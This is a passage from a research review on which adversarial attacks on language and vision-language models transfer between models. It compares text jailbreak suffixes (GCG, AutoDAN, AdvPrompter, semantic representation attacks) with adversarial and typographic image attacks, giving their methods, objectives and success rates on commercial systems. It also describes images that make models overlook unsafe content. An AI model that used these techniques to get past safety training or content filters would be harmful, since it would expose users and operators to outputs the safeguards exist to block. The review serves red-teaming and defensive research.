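| AdvPrompter | 16 | 19.5 | 67.5 |

The more readable the attack, the worse it did on the source model. But AdvPrompter beat both of the others on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even with a single try. This matches the overfitting argument, which predicts that a readable attack will be weaker on its source and stronger on its targets.

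But AdvPrompter has a different advantage, because it writes a new suffix for every request, while the GCG and AutoDAN attacks in this test used one suffix for all requests. A general-purpose suffix can't refer to the subject of the request. Paulus and colleagues credit the improvement on the GPT models to the adaptability and variety of the suffixes. To separate this advantage from readability, somebody would have to train a similar model to write gibberish for each request.

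The gain from readability also disappears on some target models. *Deciphering the Chaos* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reprints the transfer results as numbers, apparently with ten tries allowed. AdvPrompter succeeded on 88.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 38.5% to GPT-4, while AutoDAN succeeded on 72.1% and 9.6%. On the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat, neither attack exceeded 5%. These fluent suffixes worked about as poorly on Llama-2 as most of the gibberish that Meade and colleagues tried.

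Comparisons like these depend heavily on the number of tries. If each attempt has a 10% chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - 0.1)^{10} \approx 0.65$$

Repeated attempts gain less than this in reality, because when one suffix fails on a request, the next tends to fail too. AdvPrompter's success rate was 19.5% with one try. Ten independent tries would raise it to 89%, but the measured rate was 67.5%. That is still more than a threefold increase without any improvement in the individual prompts. Readable attacks often benefit more from repeated tries in practice, since a trained model can produce ten suffixes in seconds, while each new GCG suffix requires another long search.

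How researchers judge success can also favour readable prompts. A readable suffix may change how the model interprets the request. Paulus and colleagues describe a request for help carrying out cyberbullying whose suffix made it look like a request to raise awareness of it. The model explained how to recognise and prevent cyberbullying, and the automatic check counted this as a successful attack because the answer contained no refusal.

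Paulus and colleagues repeated some of their tests on source models with a stricter judge, GPT-4, which scored how harmful each answer was. On Mistral-7B with one try, GCG had the lowest success rate when they counted refusals, at 46.2%, behind AutoDAN at 51.9% and AdvPrompter at 54.3%. Under the stricter judge, GCG had the highest, at 41.4%, ahead of AdvPrompter at 35.1% and AutoDAN at 23.4%. This contradicts their statement that the choice of judge leaves the order of the methods unchanged. These figures don't measure transfer, but they suggest that harmless answers account for some of the readable attacks' lead, including AutoDAN's, in transfer tests scored by refusal phrases.

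### Rewriting gibberish in plain language

Instead of searching for a readable prompt, an attacker can start with gibberish and try to put its meaning into ordinary language. Li and colleagues used an improved version of GCG to build garbled suffixes on several open models. They then asked an open model to interpret each garbled prompt and rewrite it as a normal paragraph. With Llama-3.1-8B as both the source model and the rewriter, average perplexity fell from about 2,000 to 14, and success on five OpenAI models rose by 45.5 percentage points. (The perplexity of the garbled version looks low next to AutoDAN's comparison because it covers the whole prompt, including the readable request.)

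That gain is probably inflated, because Li and colleagues made ten rewrites of each garbled prompt and seem to have compared them with a single garbled one. Their main experiment is fairer because it used ten different gibberish suffixes per request. It tested both attacks on seven commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic with the same 200 requests. On average, the gibberish prompts succeeded 42.6% of the time and the rewritten prompts 81.8%.

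This 39-point gap reflects both the rewriting and two later additions to the method. Li and colleagues also tested the method without those additions, and the averages on the same seven models show how much each part contributed.

| Prompts sent | Average success (%) |
|---|---|
| Request alone | 9.6 |
| Request with garbled suffixes | 42.6 |
| Rewrites of the request and one garbled suffix | 61.8 |
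| The same, with a second garbled suffix added before rewriting | 68.3 |
| The same, with the request itself reworded first | 81.8 |

Rewriting alone accounts for about 19 points, or half of the total. The second suffix adds 6.5 points, and rewording the attacker's original request adds 13.5. That request was already in plain English, so the gain from rewording it is not evidence of whether gibberish should be made readable.

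The 19-point gain may also be slightly too high, because Li and colleagues picked the suffix that did best out of five on GPT-4o-mini, one of the seven targets. Averaged over all five suffixes, the rewrites succeeded on GPT-4o-mini 53.9% of the time, compared with 27.5% for ten garbled suffixes, so a substantial gain remains.

The benefit of rewriting garbled prompts into readable ones varied a great deal between target models. On GPT-3.5, the garbled prompts succeeded 91.5% of the time and the full rewriting method reached 96.0%. On GPT-4 Turbo, the rates were 25.5% and 88.0%. Rewriting helped most where the garbled prompts had transferred badly, which fits Li and colleagues' explanation that a new model tends to overlook information in garbled text.

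The rewriting model might instead be inventing its own jailbreaks, using the garbled suffix as little more than inspiration. In tests on GPT-4o-mini, the choice of rewriter did matter. The best success rate for suffixes built on Vicuna-13B was 46.5% when Llama-3.1-8B rewrote them and 29.5% when Vicuna-13B did. But when Llama-3.1-8B did all the rewriting, the average success rate still ranged from 32.4% for suffixes built on Llama-2-7B to 53.9% for suffixes built on Llama-3.1-8B itself. If the rewriter had ignored the original suffixes, it would have done equally well with all of them.

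Li and colleagues also used Llama-3.1-8B as the attacking model in three established methods that don't use gibberish. PAP rephrases a request using persuasion techniques, while PAIR and TAP have the attacking model revise its prompts in response to the target's answers. PAP and PAIR averaged 30% and TAP averaged 46.5%, all below the 61.8% for the simplest version of the rewriting method, so something in the garbled suffixes seems to have helped. This is only a partial control, because the three methods also give the attacking model different instructions. A better control would have the same model rewrite the bare request ten times under the same instructions and send the results straight to the targets, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

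Even if the suffix supplies useful ideas, they may not be why it worked as gibberish. A rewriter may turn a few stray words about style into a clear stylistic instruction that happens to be effective. Li and colleagues showed that such instructions can work independently of the suffix. When they added some of the instructions they had discovered to an existing handwritten jailbreak, its success rate on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 60.5% to 73.5%. But that experiment tests the plain instructions, and the garbled original may have affected its source model in another way.

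The rewrites sometimes changed the task as well. In one published example, a request for a persuasive article became a request for a satirical one, and in another, a request for specific steps became one for general strategies. A model might be more likely to answer the milder version. Li and colleagues used a trained classifier to judge whether answers were harmful, which should catch more of these cases than a search for refusal phrases. However, they didn't report how often the meaning changed.

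### Attacks that accept any harmful answer

In *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025) made readability a strict requirement. Their search extends a prompt one token at a time and discards any token whose probability is below a threshold of $1/\tau$. Since the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1, at most $\tau$ tokens can pass at each step. With $\tau = 20$, that is at most 20 tokens out of a vocabulary of about 32,000.

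The search also has a looser goal than GCG's, since it doesn't require one particular agreeing phrase. A separate model checks whether the answer is harmful, whatever its wording. The table shows results for attacks given 60 seconds to build each prompt on Vicuna-7B. BEAST is a faster search that samples its tokens. "Genetic AutoDAN" mutates handwritten jailbreaks and is a different method from Zhu and colleagues' AutoDAN.

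| Attack | Perplexity | Success on Vicuna-7B, source (%) | Success on Vicuna-13B (%) | Success on Mistral-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 27 | 5.4 | 1.9 | 21.2 |
| GCG | 6,573 | 73.7 | 5.2 | 24.8 |
| BEAST | 157 | 93.7 | 19.2 | 45.6 |
| Genetic AutoDAN | 62 | 79.0 | 27.3 | 98.1 |
| Semantic representation attack | 19 | 97.5 | 87.9 | 98.9 |

The four attacks rank in the same order by readability and by transfer, on both targets. GCG hardly improved on the bare request, but its result deserves the least weight because it had only one minute per prompt. Paulus and colleagues report that earlier methods such as GCG normally take at least 20. BEAST is a better comparison because it was nearly as strong as the semantic attack on the source model. On Vicuna-13B, it succeeded only about a fifth as often as the semantic attack.

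Within a single method, BEAST, less readable prompts transferred better, though. When BEAST ran for 60 seconds instead of 15, the perplexity of its prompts nearly doubled, from 82 to 157. Its success rate also rose, from 75% to 94% on the source model, from 15.8% to 19.2% on Vicuna-13B and from 31.7% to 45.6% on Mistral-7B, presumably because the longer search found stronger attacks. Other differences between the four methods may therefore explain why the more readable prompts seemed to transfer better.

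The looser goal is an obvious candidate, since Yang and colleagues and Nurlanov and colleagues had already strengthened garbled attacks with similar changes.

Varying only $\tau$ would isolate the effect of readability on transfer. Lian and colleagues varied it from 10 to 1,000 but measured success only on the source model, Vicuna-13B, so whether a stricter threshold improves transfer remains unknown. After 15 seconds, the success rate was 86.7% with a threshold of 20 and 75.4% with a threshold of 1,000. After four minutes, it was 96.2% with either threshold. The stricter threshold therefore made the search faster without lowering the final success rate, contrary to the usual assumption that readability weakens an attack on its source model.

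### Tests on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5

The extended version of the attack is one of the few that have been tested on newer commercial models. *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2026) added a variant that always uses Vicuna-7B to guide the search and extends the prompt by several tokens at a time. The table gives success rates as percentages.

| Attack | Is the prompt readable? | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
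|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | Yes | 16.3 | 0.0 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | Yes | 4.3 | 0.0 |
| PAP | Yes | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| GCG, transfer version | No | 31.3 | 0.0 |
| PAIR | Yes | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| TAP | Yes | 43.3 | 0.0 |
| Semantic attack, original | Yes | 44.3 | 1.7 |
| Semantic attack, guided by Vicuna-7B | Yes | 46.7 | 18.7 |

On GPT-4.1, the semantic attacks did only slightly better than TAP. The gibberish did much worse than the best readable attacks but much better than the other two. On GPT-5, only the guided version worked more than occasionally. Lian and colleagues report that a separate content filter blocked many of the answers after the model had begun to comply, so the model itself may have been more vulnerable than the 18.7% figure suggests.

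On GPT-5, the guided search had a success rate of 1.7% when it added one token at a time, 16.7% with two, 18.7% with four and 16.0% with eight. The difference between 1.7% and 18.7% can't come from readability alone, since both versions enforce it. Lian and colleagues think longer pieces help because they preserve more of the meaning.

Adding several tokens at once also relaxes the readability rule slightly. If $\tau$ is 20, each single token needs a probability of at least 5%. For a pair, only the product of the two probabilities has to exceed $1/20^2$, or 0.25%. A pair with probabilities of 50% and 1% passes because their product is 0.5%, although the second token would have failed by itself. The improvement might therefore come from allowing a few less predictable words. The experiment can't distinguish this from Lian and colleagues' explanation.

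They also offer a theorem to explain why readable prompts should transfer. Let $P_S(\Phi \mid x)$ be the probability that the source model gives an answer with harmful meaning $\Phi$ to prompt $x$, and $P_T(\Phi \mid x)$ the same probability for the target. If the perplexity of $x$ is below $\tau$, then

$$|P_S(\Phi \mid x) - P_T(\Phi \mid x)| \le \varepsilon(\tau) + \delta(P_S, P_T)$$

The first term on the right never decreases as the perplexity limit rises, and the second measures how differently the two models represent natural language. The idea is reasonable because two models trained on similar text should behave most alike on text of that kind and may behave very differently on gibberish.

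Lian and colleagues describe this as a guarantee of transfer, which is too strong. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound is only useful if its right-hand side is well below 1, and the theorem gives no value for it. Safety training also changes how models respond to harmful requests in particular, and it varies between companies, so $\delta$ could be large for those requests. The results on GPT-5 suggest that $\delta$ is large. The guided attack succeeded on every request to Vicuna-7B and on 18.7% of those to GPT-5, a gap of about 0.8, although the content filter accounts for some of it.

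The same work reports an average success rate of 99.7% across 26 open models, including Llama-2, which had resisted AutoDAN and AdvPrompter. That would be extraordinary transfer if every prompt came from Vicuna-7B alone. However, the published algorithm does not make clear whether the search could also test candidates on the target model. If it could, the success rate would reflect both transfer and repeated attempts guided by the target's responses.

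### When gibberish transfers better

Automated optimisation or rewriting produced all the readable attacks that beat GCG by a wide margin. Readable prompts made without either often do worse than gibberish. In the tests on GPT-4.1, human-written jailbreaks succeeded only 4.3% of the time, less often than the bare request. A recognisable trick may have triggered refusals of requests that the model would otherwise have answered.

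Lian and colleagues' 2025 results include the same comparison on 18 open models. The transfer version of GCG succeeded 60.2% of the time on average, compared with 48.0% for human jailbreaks, 28.1% for PAP and 43.4% for the request alone. GCG beat the human jailbreaks on 14 of the 18 models. Some of those models may have been among the sources for the GCG suffixes, which would inflate GCG's average, but the gap was also large on models from other families, such as Koala and Baichuan.

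Li and colleagues found a more extreme case. On Claude 3 Haiku, ten garbled suffixes succeeded 58.0% of the time, compared with 6.0% for PAP. A handwritten jailbreak that worked on 92.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 worked on none of the requests to Haiku. Although the handwritten prompt was readable, it depended on weaknesses that GPT-3.5 had and Haiku lacked. A developer can also learn to recognise a popular jailbreak and train a model to refuse it.

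But readable prompts did better on R2D2, a model its developers hardened against attacks. TAP's readable prompts succeeded 77.3% of the time, while the transferred gibberish never worked, although the bare request succeeded 24.5% of the time. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in image classifiers, where style edits did better than noise mainly on models with adversarial training. Which kind of attack transfers better seems to depend partly on which kind the target's developers prepared for.

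### Readable prompts that nobody can explain

A person can understand every word of a fluent prompt without knowing which part made it work. Zhu and colleagues sorted some of AutoDAN's suffixes into strategies that people also use, such as moving a request into an unusual setting or adding detailed instructions about format. This suggests that the search rediscovered familiar tricks. But most of one suffix in their role-playing category, taken literally, is a reason not to comply. It includes a reminder that encouraging illegal activity is forbidden, and it ends with a request for something harmless.

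Some fluent suffixes succeed without being optimised. Paulus and colleagues sampled natural continuations of each request from an untrained Llama-2-7B, and the chance of success on Vicuna-7B rose steadily with the number of tries. They concluded that variety is useful in itself. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, got almost no successes when they removed AutoDAN's attack term and kept only its readability term. However, they had less variety because they tested a single suffix on many requests, and they used a stricter judge.

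If a suffix works through its meaning, a faithful paraphrase should work about as well. Researchers could paraphrase a large set of successful readable suffixes and test both versions on the source model and on new ones. Suffixes that fail when paraphrased would depend on their exact wording, and their transfer rates would show whether readable suffixes can transfer well even when their meaning isn't what makes them work.

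## What changes when a model takes both images and text?

A vision-language model takes both images and text and answers in text, so an attacker can put the attack in an image. Images suit automated searches because pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so the search can follow the gradient directly instead of swapping tokens one at a time. Noise often transfers between image classifiers, and gibberish sometimes transfers between chatbots, so adversarial images might transfer between vision-language models too.

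Some adversarial images transfer between models and some don't, but readability doesn't seem to explain the difference. Images optimised to make a model answer harmful requests almost never work on a different model, while images optimised to make a model misdescribe a photograph now work on most leading commercial systems. A person couldn't tell from either kind of image why it works.

### How a picture reaches the language model

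Most open vision-language models have three parts. An encoder, often CLIP, turns the picture into a list of vectors. A connector, usually a small network, converts these into the kind of vector that the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted picture and the user's text as a single sequence. If $E$ is the encoder and $C$ the connector, the probability of an answer $r$ to a request $q$ about picture $x$ is

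$$p(r \mid C(E(x)),\, q)$$

Developers usually train the connector to join an existing encoder and language model. Some train the connector alone first and then train it together with the language model (two-stage training), while others train both together from the start (one-stage training).

An attacker can target either the encoding $E(x)$ or the model's final probability. Making $E(x)$ resemble the encoding of another picture may be enough to change how the model describes an image. To get a harmful answer, the attacker usually optimizes the final probability through all three parts of the chain.

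### Jailbreak images that work only on their source models

Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open models. They paired harmful requests $q_n$ with harmful answers $r_n$ and searched for one image that made all of these answers likely on every source model $f$:

$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{f} \sum_{n} \log p_f(r_n \mid x, q_n)$$

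Another model, Claude 3 Opus, then scored how harmful and useful the answers were.

An image optimized on a single source model always worked on that model. The search took fewer than 500 steps, whether or not the language model had safety training. But these images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or the same language model.

Adding source models didn't improve transfer. Three images, each built against its own group of eight models, worked on all eight of their source models, including on new requests, but on no model outside the group. The search needed about as many steps for eight models as for one and reached the same loss, which may explain why the larger group didn't help. Using several source models improves transfer if the search can succeed on all of them only by exploiting something they share. An image apparently has enough room for the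 search to exploit each model's quirks separately.

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for cases where transfer would be easier. They took four models with the same encoder, language model and randomly initialised connector, and varied only the amount of extra training data. An image built on one of the four raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 87.5% on the source model. They also built an image on a model after one pass through its training data and tested it on later versions of the same model. The image kept some of its effect for a while, but after three passes the score was about 40%, not far above the 30% without an attack.

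Adversarial images made using eight near-identical source models transferred strongly to a ninth, with scores close to the maximum. They had no effect on a target trained in two stages, although it had started from the same encoder, language model and connector as the others. The connector may be the cause, since training it alone first could lead it to convert images differently.

Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly do not rule out transferable image jailbreaks. However, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, independently failed to produce them with a different model design. Their source model, Chameleon-7B, has no connector. It converts pictures into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and its developers trained it on text and picture tokens together from the start. The conversion blocks the gradient, so the team trained a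 small network to approximate the conversion and ran the attack through that network. They did not limit how strange the image could look.

The best image got harmful answers to 72.5% of 80 new requests on the source model. On the larger Chameleon-30B, no image worked. On LLaVA-1.6, which has the usual three parts, 10.0% of requests got harmful answers with the images, compared with 8.8% without an attack, a difference of one request out of 80.

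Part of this failure has a simpler cause, which is that the images depend on the approximation used to make them. The 72.5% comes from tests that kept the approximation in place. In a related test, images made with the same approximation succeeded 70.0% of the time with it and never without it, even on their own source model. Images made with a second approximation are a fairer test because they still succeeded 47.5% of the time on the ordinary version of the source model, but they did no better on the other two models.

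Rando and colleagues also built garbled text with GCG on the same source model. The best of three strings raised success on LLaVA-1.6 from 8.8% to 41.3%, although another lowered it to 7.5%. The garbled text and the images were both unreadable and had similar objectives, so readability can't explain the gap in transfer between them.

The same experiment shows that perplexity is a poor measure of readability for images. Chameleon predicts image tokens the same way it predicts words, so its perplexity covers both. Prompts with a jailbreak image had lower perplexity than prompts with an ordinary image, even though the attack distorted the jailbreak image without constraint.

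### Attacks that change the description

Attacks on how a model describes a picture have a very different record. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, introduced M-Attack. The attacker chooses a photograph $x$ and a target picture $x_{\text{target}}$ of something else, then changes each pixel value of the photograph by at most 16 levels out of 255. At each step, the method takes a random crop of the altered photograph, enlarges it, and makes its encoding more similar to the target picture's. With $m$ source encoders $E_1, \dots, E_m$, the attack is

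$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \cos\big(E_j(\text{crop}(x+\delta)),\; E_j(x_{\text{target}})\big)$$

where the cosine measures how closely two encodings point in the same direction. No language model appears in this formula. The source models were three versions of CLIP.

The team asked the target model to describe both the altered photograph and the target picture, then had a language model score how similar the two descriptions were. An attack counted as successful if the score exceeded 0.3. M-Attack succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-4o, 78% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The best earlier attack succeeded 42%, 48% and 23% of the time on the same models.

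A score of 0.3 is a low threshold. The team also labelled each target picture with several keywords, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4o's description matched at least a quarter of the keywords for 82% of the images, more than half for 54%, and all of them for only 13%. The description therefore typically shares some content with the target picture but doesn't fully describe it.

Two attacks from 2026 raised success on newer systems. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, introduced O-Attack, which uses the same three encoders as M-Attack. It compares encodings at several late layers instead of only the last, and randomly switches off parts of the encoders during the search. It also penalises uneven results. If $\mu$ is the average similarity to the target across encoders and crops, and $\sigma^2$ is its variance, the attack maximises

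$$\mu(\delta) - \lambda\,\sigma^2(\delta)$$

plus a similar term for written captions. An image that does extremely well on one encoder and badly on another therefore scores worse than one that does fairly well on both. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, took a different approach with an attack called VISTA. They cover parts of the photograph, check how an open vision-language model's description changes, and concentrate the attack on the regions that matter most.

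| Attack | Source encoders | What counts as success | Success on targets (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | Three versions of CLIP | Similarity above 0.3 | GPT-4o 95, Gemini 2.0 Flash 78, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 29 |
| O-Attack | The same three | Similarity above 0.5 | GPT-5.4 77, Gemini 3.1 81, Claude 4.6 82 |
| VISTA | CLIP, SigLIP, DINOv2 and encoders from open vision-language models | Description agrees with the target picture | Up to 93 across GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |

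VISTA's 93% is its best result when the attacker never queries the target model. With some queries, its best result was 97%. O-Attack's figures, by contrast, are averages over 1,000 photographs. It succeeded 77.1% of the time across ten leading commercial models and 81.7% across 14 other models. Its lowest rate was 49.2%, on a model called Seed 2.0.

Nie and colleagues also tested the older attacks under their stricter threshold. M-Attack succeeded 29.1% of the time on GPT-5.4, down from 95% on GPT-4o, though the stricter threshold accounts for some of the drop. On Claude 4.6 it succeeded 42.8% of the time, compared with 29% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the looser threshold, so newer models are evidently not always harder to fool this way.

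Besides changing captions, O-Attack cut the average accuracy of six commercial models on questions about pictures from 60.7% to 16.1%. More reasoning didn't reliably help. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack's success rate rose from 64% without reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort. Li, Zhao and colleagues had found M-Attack about equally successful on reasoning and non-reasoning models, and suggested that reasoning takes place only in text. If the encoder has misrepresented the picture, the model reasons from a wrong description.

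### Do the better attacks draw the target object?

According to their papers, M-Attack and O-Attack both transfer better because their changes carry more meaning. So these attacks may not count against readable inputs, even though their faint, computed changes transfer very well.

Li, Zhao and colleagues found that the changes made by earlier failed attacks were spread almost evenly, like random noise, with no clear detail. The target models sometimes detected a change without identifying it, and used words such as "blurry" or "abstract". This happened in 6% to 21% of the failures on GPT-4o and 45% to 76% on Gemini. M-Attack's cropping concentrates the changes near the centre of the picture and gives them finer structure.

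But cropping also makes it harder to overfit. Without it, the altered photographs reached the highest similarity to the target picture on the source encoders but had the lowest success rate on the target models. Rotating or shifting the picture during the search also worked fairly well, while changing its colours did not. Better transfer and visible structure may therefore be two separate effects of cropping.

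Nie and colleagues report that O-Attack's changes, when amplified, show cleaner contours of the target object than those of earlier attacks. They infer that the attack follows the target's meaning instead of fitting noise specific to the source encoders. Their evidence is three pairs of pictures. They didn't measure the contours or ask people to identify the objects, and their written comparison covers three of the weaker attacks but not the two strongest rivals, M-Attack-V2 and MPCAttack. Those two averaged 65.5% and 64.6% on the ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack.

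The objective rewards any change that makes the photograph's encoding more like the target picture's, so one would also expect contours of the target object to appear. Images built to fool many classifiers can look meaningful for a similar reason, without the visible part causing most of their effect.

Noticeable structure is not enough for an attack to transfer. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe the changes made by an earlier attack, AnyAttack, as rough, template-like shapes that are easy to notice, yet AnyAttack averaged only 2.1% in the 2026 test. However, these shapes may not have resembled the target object.

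O-Attack's images would allow a much better test, because 1,000 altered photographs and 24 target models provide many successes and failures to compare. Researchers could show people the amplified changes, ask what object they see, and check whether the recognisable changes fool more models. Every image would come from the same method, with the same limit on the size of the changes, so the result wouldn't depend on differences between attacks.

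### Words written in pictures

An image can also contain an attack in written words, called a typographic attack. A person can read the words and usually see why they might mislead a model. The attacker can write them without using a source model, so there is no source model to overfit.

One kind of human-readable adversarial input puts a false written label on an object. According to *QuISE* (2026), Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that such a label could override the picture's content when CLIP classified it. For example, CLIP might classify a photograph of a dog as "pizza" because somebody had written the word on it. Later work attributed this to CLIP's encoder mixing up written words with the things they name.

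*Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports that irrelevant text in an image still biases CLIP models, which serve as encoders in many current vision-language models. Its proposed remedy changes only certain circuits inside the encoder, without any training, and substantially improved several leading vision-language models' answers about images with misleading text. This is good evidence that much of the problem lies in the encoder, so models that share an encoder should share the problem.

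The other kind writes an instruction in the picture. FigStep, by Gong and colleagues, displays a harmful request as an image of text, in the hope that safety training on ordinary text won't apply. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) tested the basic idea by sending 1,000 harmful prompts once as text and once as images of that text.

| Target model | Success as text (%) | Success as a picture (%) |
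|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47 | 22 |

On two other models, Qwen3-VL-4B and Mistral-Large-3, requests worked about equally well as text and as pictures. On average, then, moving a request into a picture didn't help the attacker on any of the four models, and it made success much less likely on GPT-4o and Claude.

Text in an image has to be legible to the model for the attack to work. Letters 6 pixels high almost never worked, and heavy blurring or noise cut success by 34% to 96%. Success also fell strongly as the distance between the image's embedding and that of the same words as text increased, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93 using two separate embedding models. These images seem to work to the extent that the model extracts the text's meaning, but it can then also identify the request as harmful and refuse it.

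This may be why FigStep has lost strength. *StructBreak* (2026) says that FigStep succeeds much less often on leading models such as GPT-5, because they read text in images better and developers have added specific defences. The decline isn't uniform. In a 2026 comparison, FigStep succeeded on 47.5% of harmful requests to GPT-4o and 58.6% to Gemini. The GPT-4o figure is much higher than the 8% for plain pictures of text, but the two tests used different requests and judging, and the 2026 comparison gives no success rate without an attack.

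### A false description and a harmful answer are different goals

The conflict between the failed image jailbreaks and the successful misdescription attacks mostly disappears once the goals are separated.

| | Changing the description | Getting a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unreadable changes to an image | Transfers to most leading models | Almost never transfers, except between near-identical models |
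| Plain words in an image | Still misleads models that use CLIP | Works on some models, but often no better than the same words as text |

An attack can change how a model describes an image by changing only the encoder's output. Every connector must pass on the content of ordinary pictures, or the model couldn't describe them. If an altered photograph has nearly the same encoding as a picture of a street market, the language model will therefore describe a street market, even though it and the connector are working normally. The attack still works only if the target's encoder reacts as the source encoders did, but encoders trained on similar pictures and captions often seem to do so.

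A jailbreak image must also give the language model a combination of vectors that changes how it responds to a harmful request. Connectors are trained to convey what pictures show, and that training does not require two connectors to treat such a combination the same way.

Schaeffer and colleagues' results support this explanation. Some of their source and target models had the same encoder, and the training they describe changes only the connector and the language model. The two models should therefore have encoded the jailbreak image identically, yet the attack worked on one and failed on the other, so it must have lost its effect after the encoder. Gupta and colleagues have a related proof that distinguishes attacks on a model's inputs from attacks on its internal representations, and they tested it on vision-language models.

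The studies also differ in that the jailbreak images had to work with many different requests, while M-Attack and O-Attack make a new image for every pair of pictures. Misdescription attacks get credit for a partial match, and their designers worked hard to prevent overfitting. A cleaner experiment would vary only the objective and keep the source models, the search and the limit on changes the same.

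Changing how a model describes a picture can still defeat a safety measure. Nie and colleagues asked models to decide whether pictures contained illegal activity, violence, sexual content or shocking content. O-Attack reduced the share of unsafe pictures detected from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models described some of the violent pictures as harmless scenes, such as a decorated kitchen. The attack worked by making the models misidentify what was in the pictures rather than by getting them to break a rule.

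### Image jailbreaks that aim at meaning

If the encoder is the part that attacks can reach reliably, an attacker might try to jailbreak a model through the encoder alone. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) still optimises the model's answers, but it uses remedies for overfitting. It applies random transformations during the search, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and targets the meaning of a harmful answer instead of its exact words.

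*Text-Anchored Semantic Perturbations for Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents TA-SPA, an attack that works entirely on the encoder and uses one version of CLIP as its only source model. The attack starts with a picture related to the harmful request, then changes each pixel value by at most 8 levels to move the picture's encoding closer in meaning to several paraphrases of the request.

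TA-SPA succeeded on 52.3% of requests to GPT-4o, 68.9% to Gemini and 35.7% to ERNIE, a commercial model from the Chinese company Baidu. On average it beat FigStep by 7 points. However, controls that the team ran on an open model, MiniGPT-4, cast doubt on whether this is the transfer that Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't find.

| Picture sent with the request | Success on MiniGPT-4 (%) |
|---|---|
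| Related picture, unaltered | 45.0 |
| Same picture with random noise | 46.0 |
| Same picture, moved directly towards the request in CLIP | 18.2 |
| Same picture with the full attack | 60.0 |

The unaltered picture, which anyone could understand, already achieved three quarters of the full attack's success rate. The optimised changes added 15 points. That is a real effect, since random noise added only one, but it is much smaller than the headline rates suggest. The team ran no such control on the commercial models, so nobody can tell how much of the 52.3% on GPT-4o came from the changes and how much from the picture or the request itself. (The paper presents the 60.0% as an average over three sets of requests, but it equals the result published for one of them, and the average of the three published results is 70.3%.)

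The most revealing result in the table is for direct matching in CLIP, which resembles M-Attack but pulls the picture towards a harmful text instead of another picture. Success fell by 27 points, so giving the picture a harmful meaning in the encoder was not enough by itself to make the model comply. Perhaps the model was more likely to refuse when the picture seemed more dangerous, or perhaps the changes only spoiled a picture that had been helping the attack.

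The full attack uses the same encoder and does better than the unaltered picture, so the two goals aren't completely separate. Most of the improvement over direct matching came from using several paraphrases of the request and pushing the image away from its original encoding. A picture can make a harmful answer more likely by supplying context, as a fictional story can in text, and that context may transfer more easily than a hidden trigger.

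### One text suffix for many pictures

An attacker can also leave the picture alone and put the attack in the text. Zeng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *GhostPrompt*, looked for a suffix that would force a fixed reply, such as "Yes", to questions about any picture. They alternated between two steps, altering a training picture to make the current suffix fail and then improving the suffix until it worked on the altered picture. With $S$ for the suffix, $r$ for the forced reply and $\delta$ for the change to the picture, the aim is

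$$\min_{S}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; -\log p(r \mid x+\delta,\; q,\; S)\Big]$$

On new photographs, the suffix for "Yes" succeeded 64% of the time on MiniGPT-4, 60% on BLIP-2 and 36% on LLaVA-1.5. "Yes" is the right answer to many questions, so some of these successes may be ordinary replies. But the suffix for "too late", an unlikely answer to most questions about a photograph, succeeded 58% of the time on MiniGPT-4.

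The suffix in this attack seems to make the model's reply depend much less on the picture. When Zeng and colleagues plotted the model's internal responses to many pictures, the responses varied with the picture under an ordinary prompt but clustered tightly when the suffix was added. The attack doesn't change what the picture shows or whether the model will help with something harmful.

The attack's objective includes a term that rewards fluent text, and removing it gives a small test of whether readability matters. Success rates barely changed, going from 62.0% to 61.6% on MiniGPT-4, from 59.7% to 61.3% on BLIP-2 and from 51.2% to 52.1% on InstructBLIP. But this test measured transfer to new images, not new models, and the prompts were gibberish with or without the term. Even with it, their average perplexity was 865, compared with 27 for the readable prompts from TAP.

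Zeng and colleagues also built suffixes using MiniGPT-4 and BLIP-2 together, then tested them on models they hadn't used in the search. These suffixes did better than the readable prompts from TAP and PAIR in two of three tests. The readable prompts were built using only MiniGPT-4, so the second source model may explain the suffixes' lead.

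## What explains which attacks transfer?

Readability predicted transfer in some experiments but not in others, so something else must matter in at least some of them. Researchers have proposed several factors: whether an attack enters through an input that all models share, how similarly two models represent text, how much an attack suppresses refusal, and how closely two models' gradients agree. They didn't propose these factors to explain the effect of readability, but each implies conditions under which a readable attack should transfer better.

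### Changing the input or changing the representation

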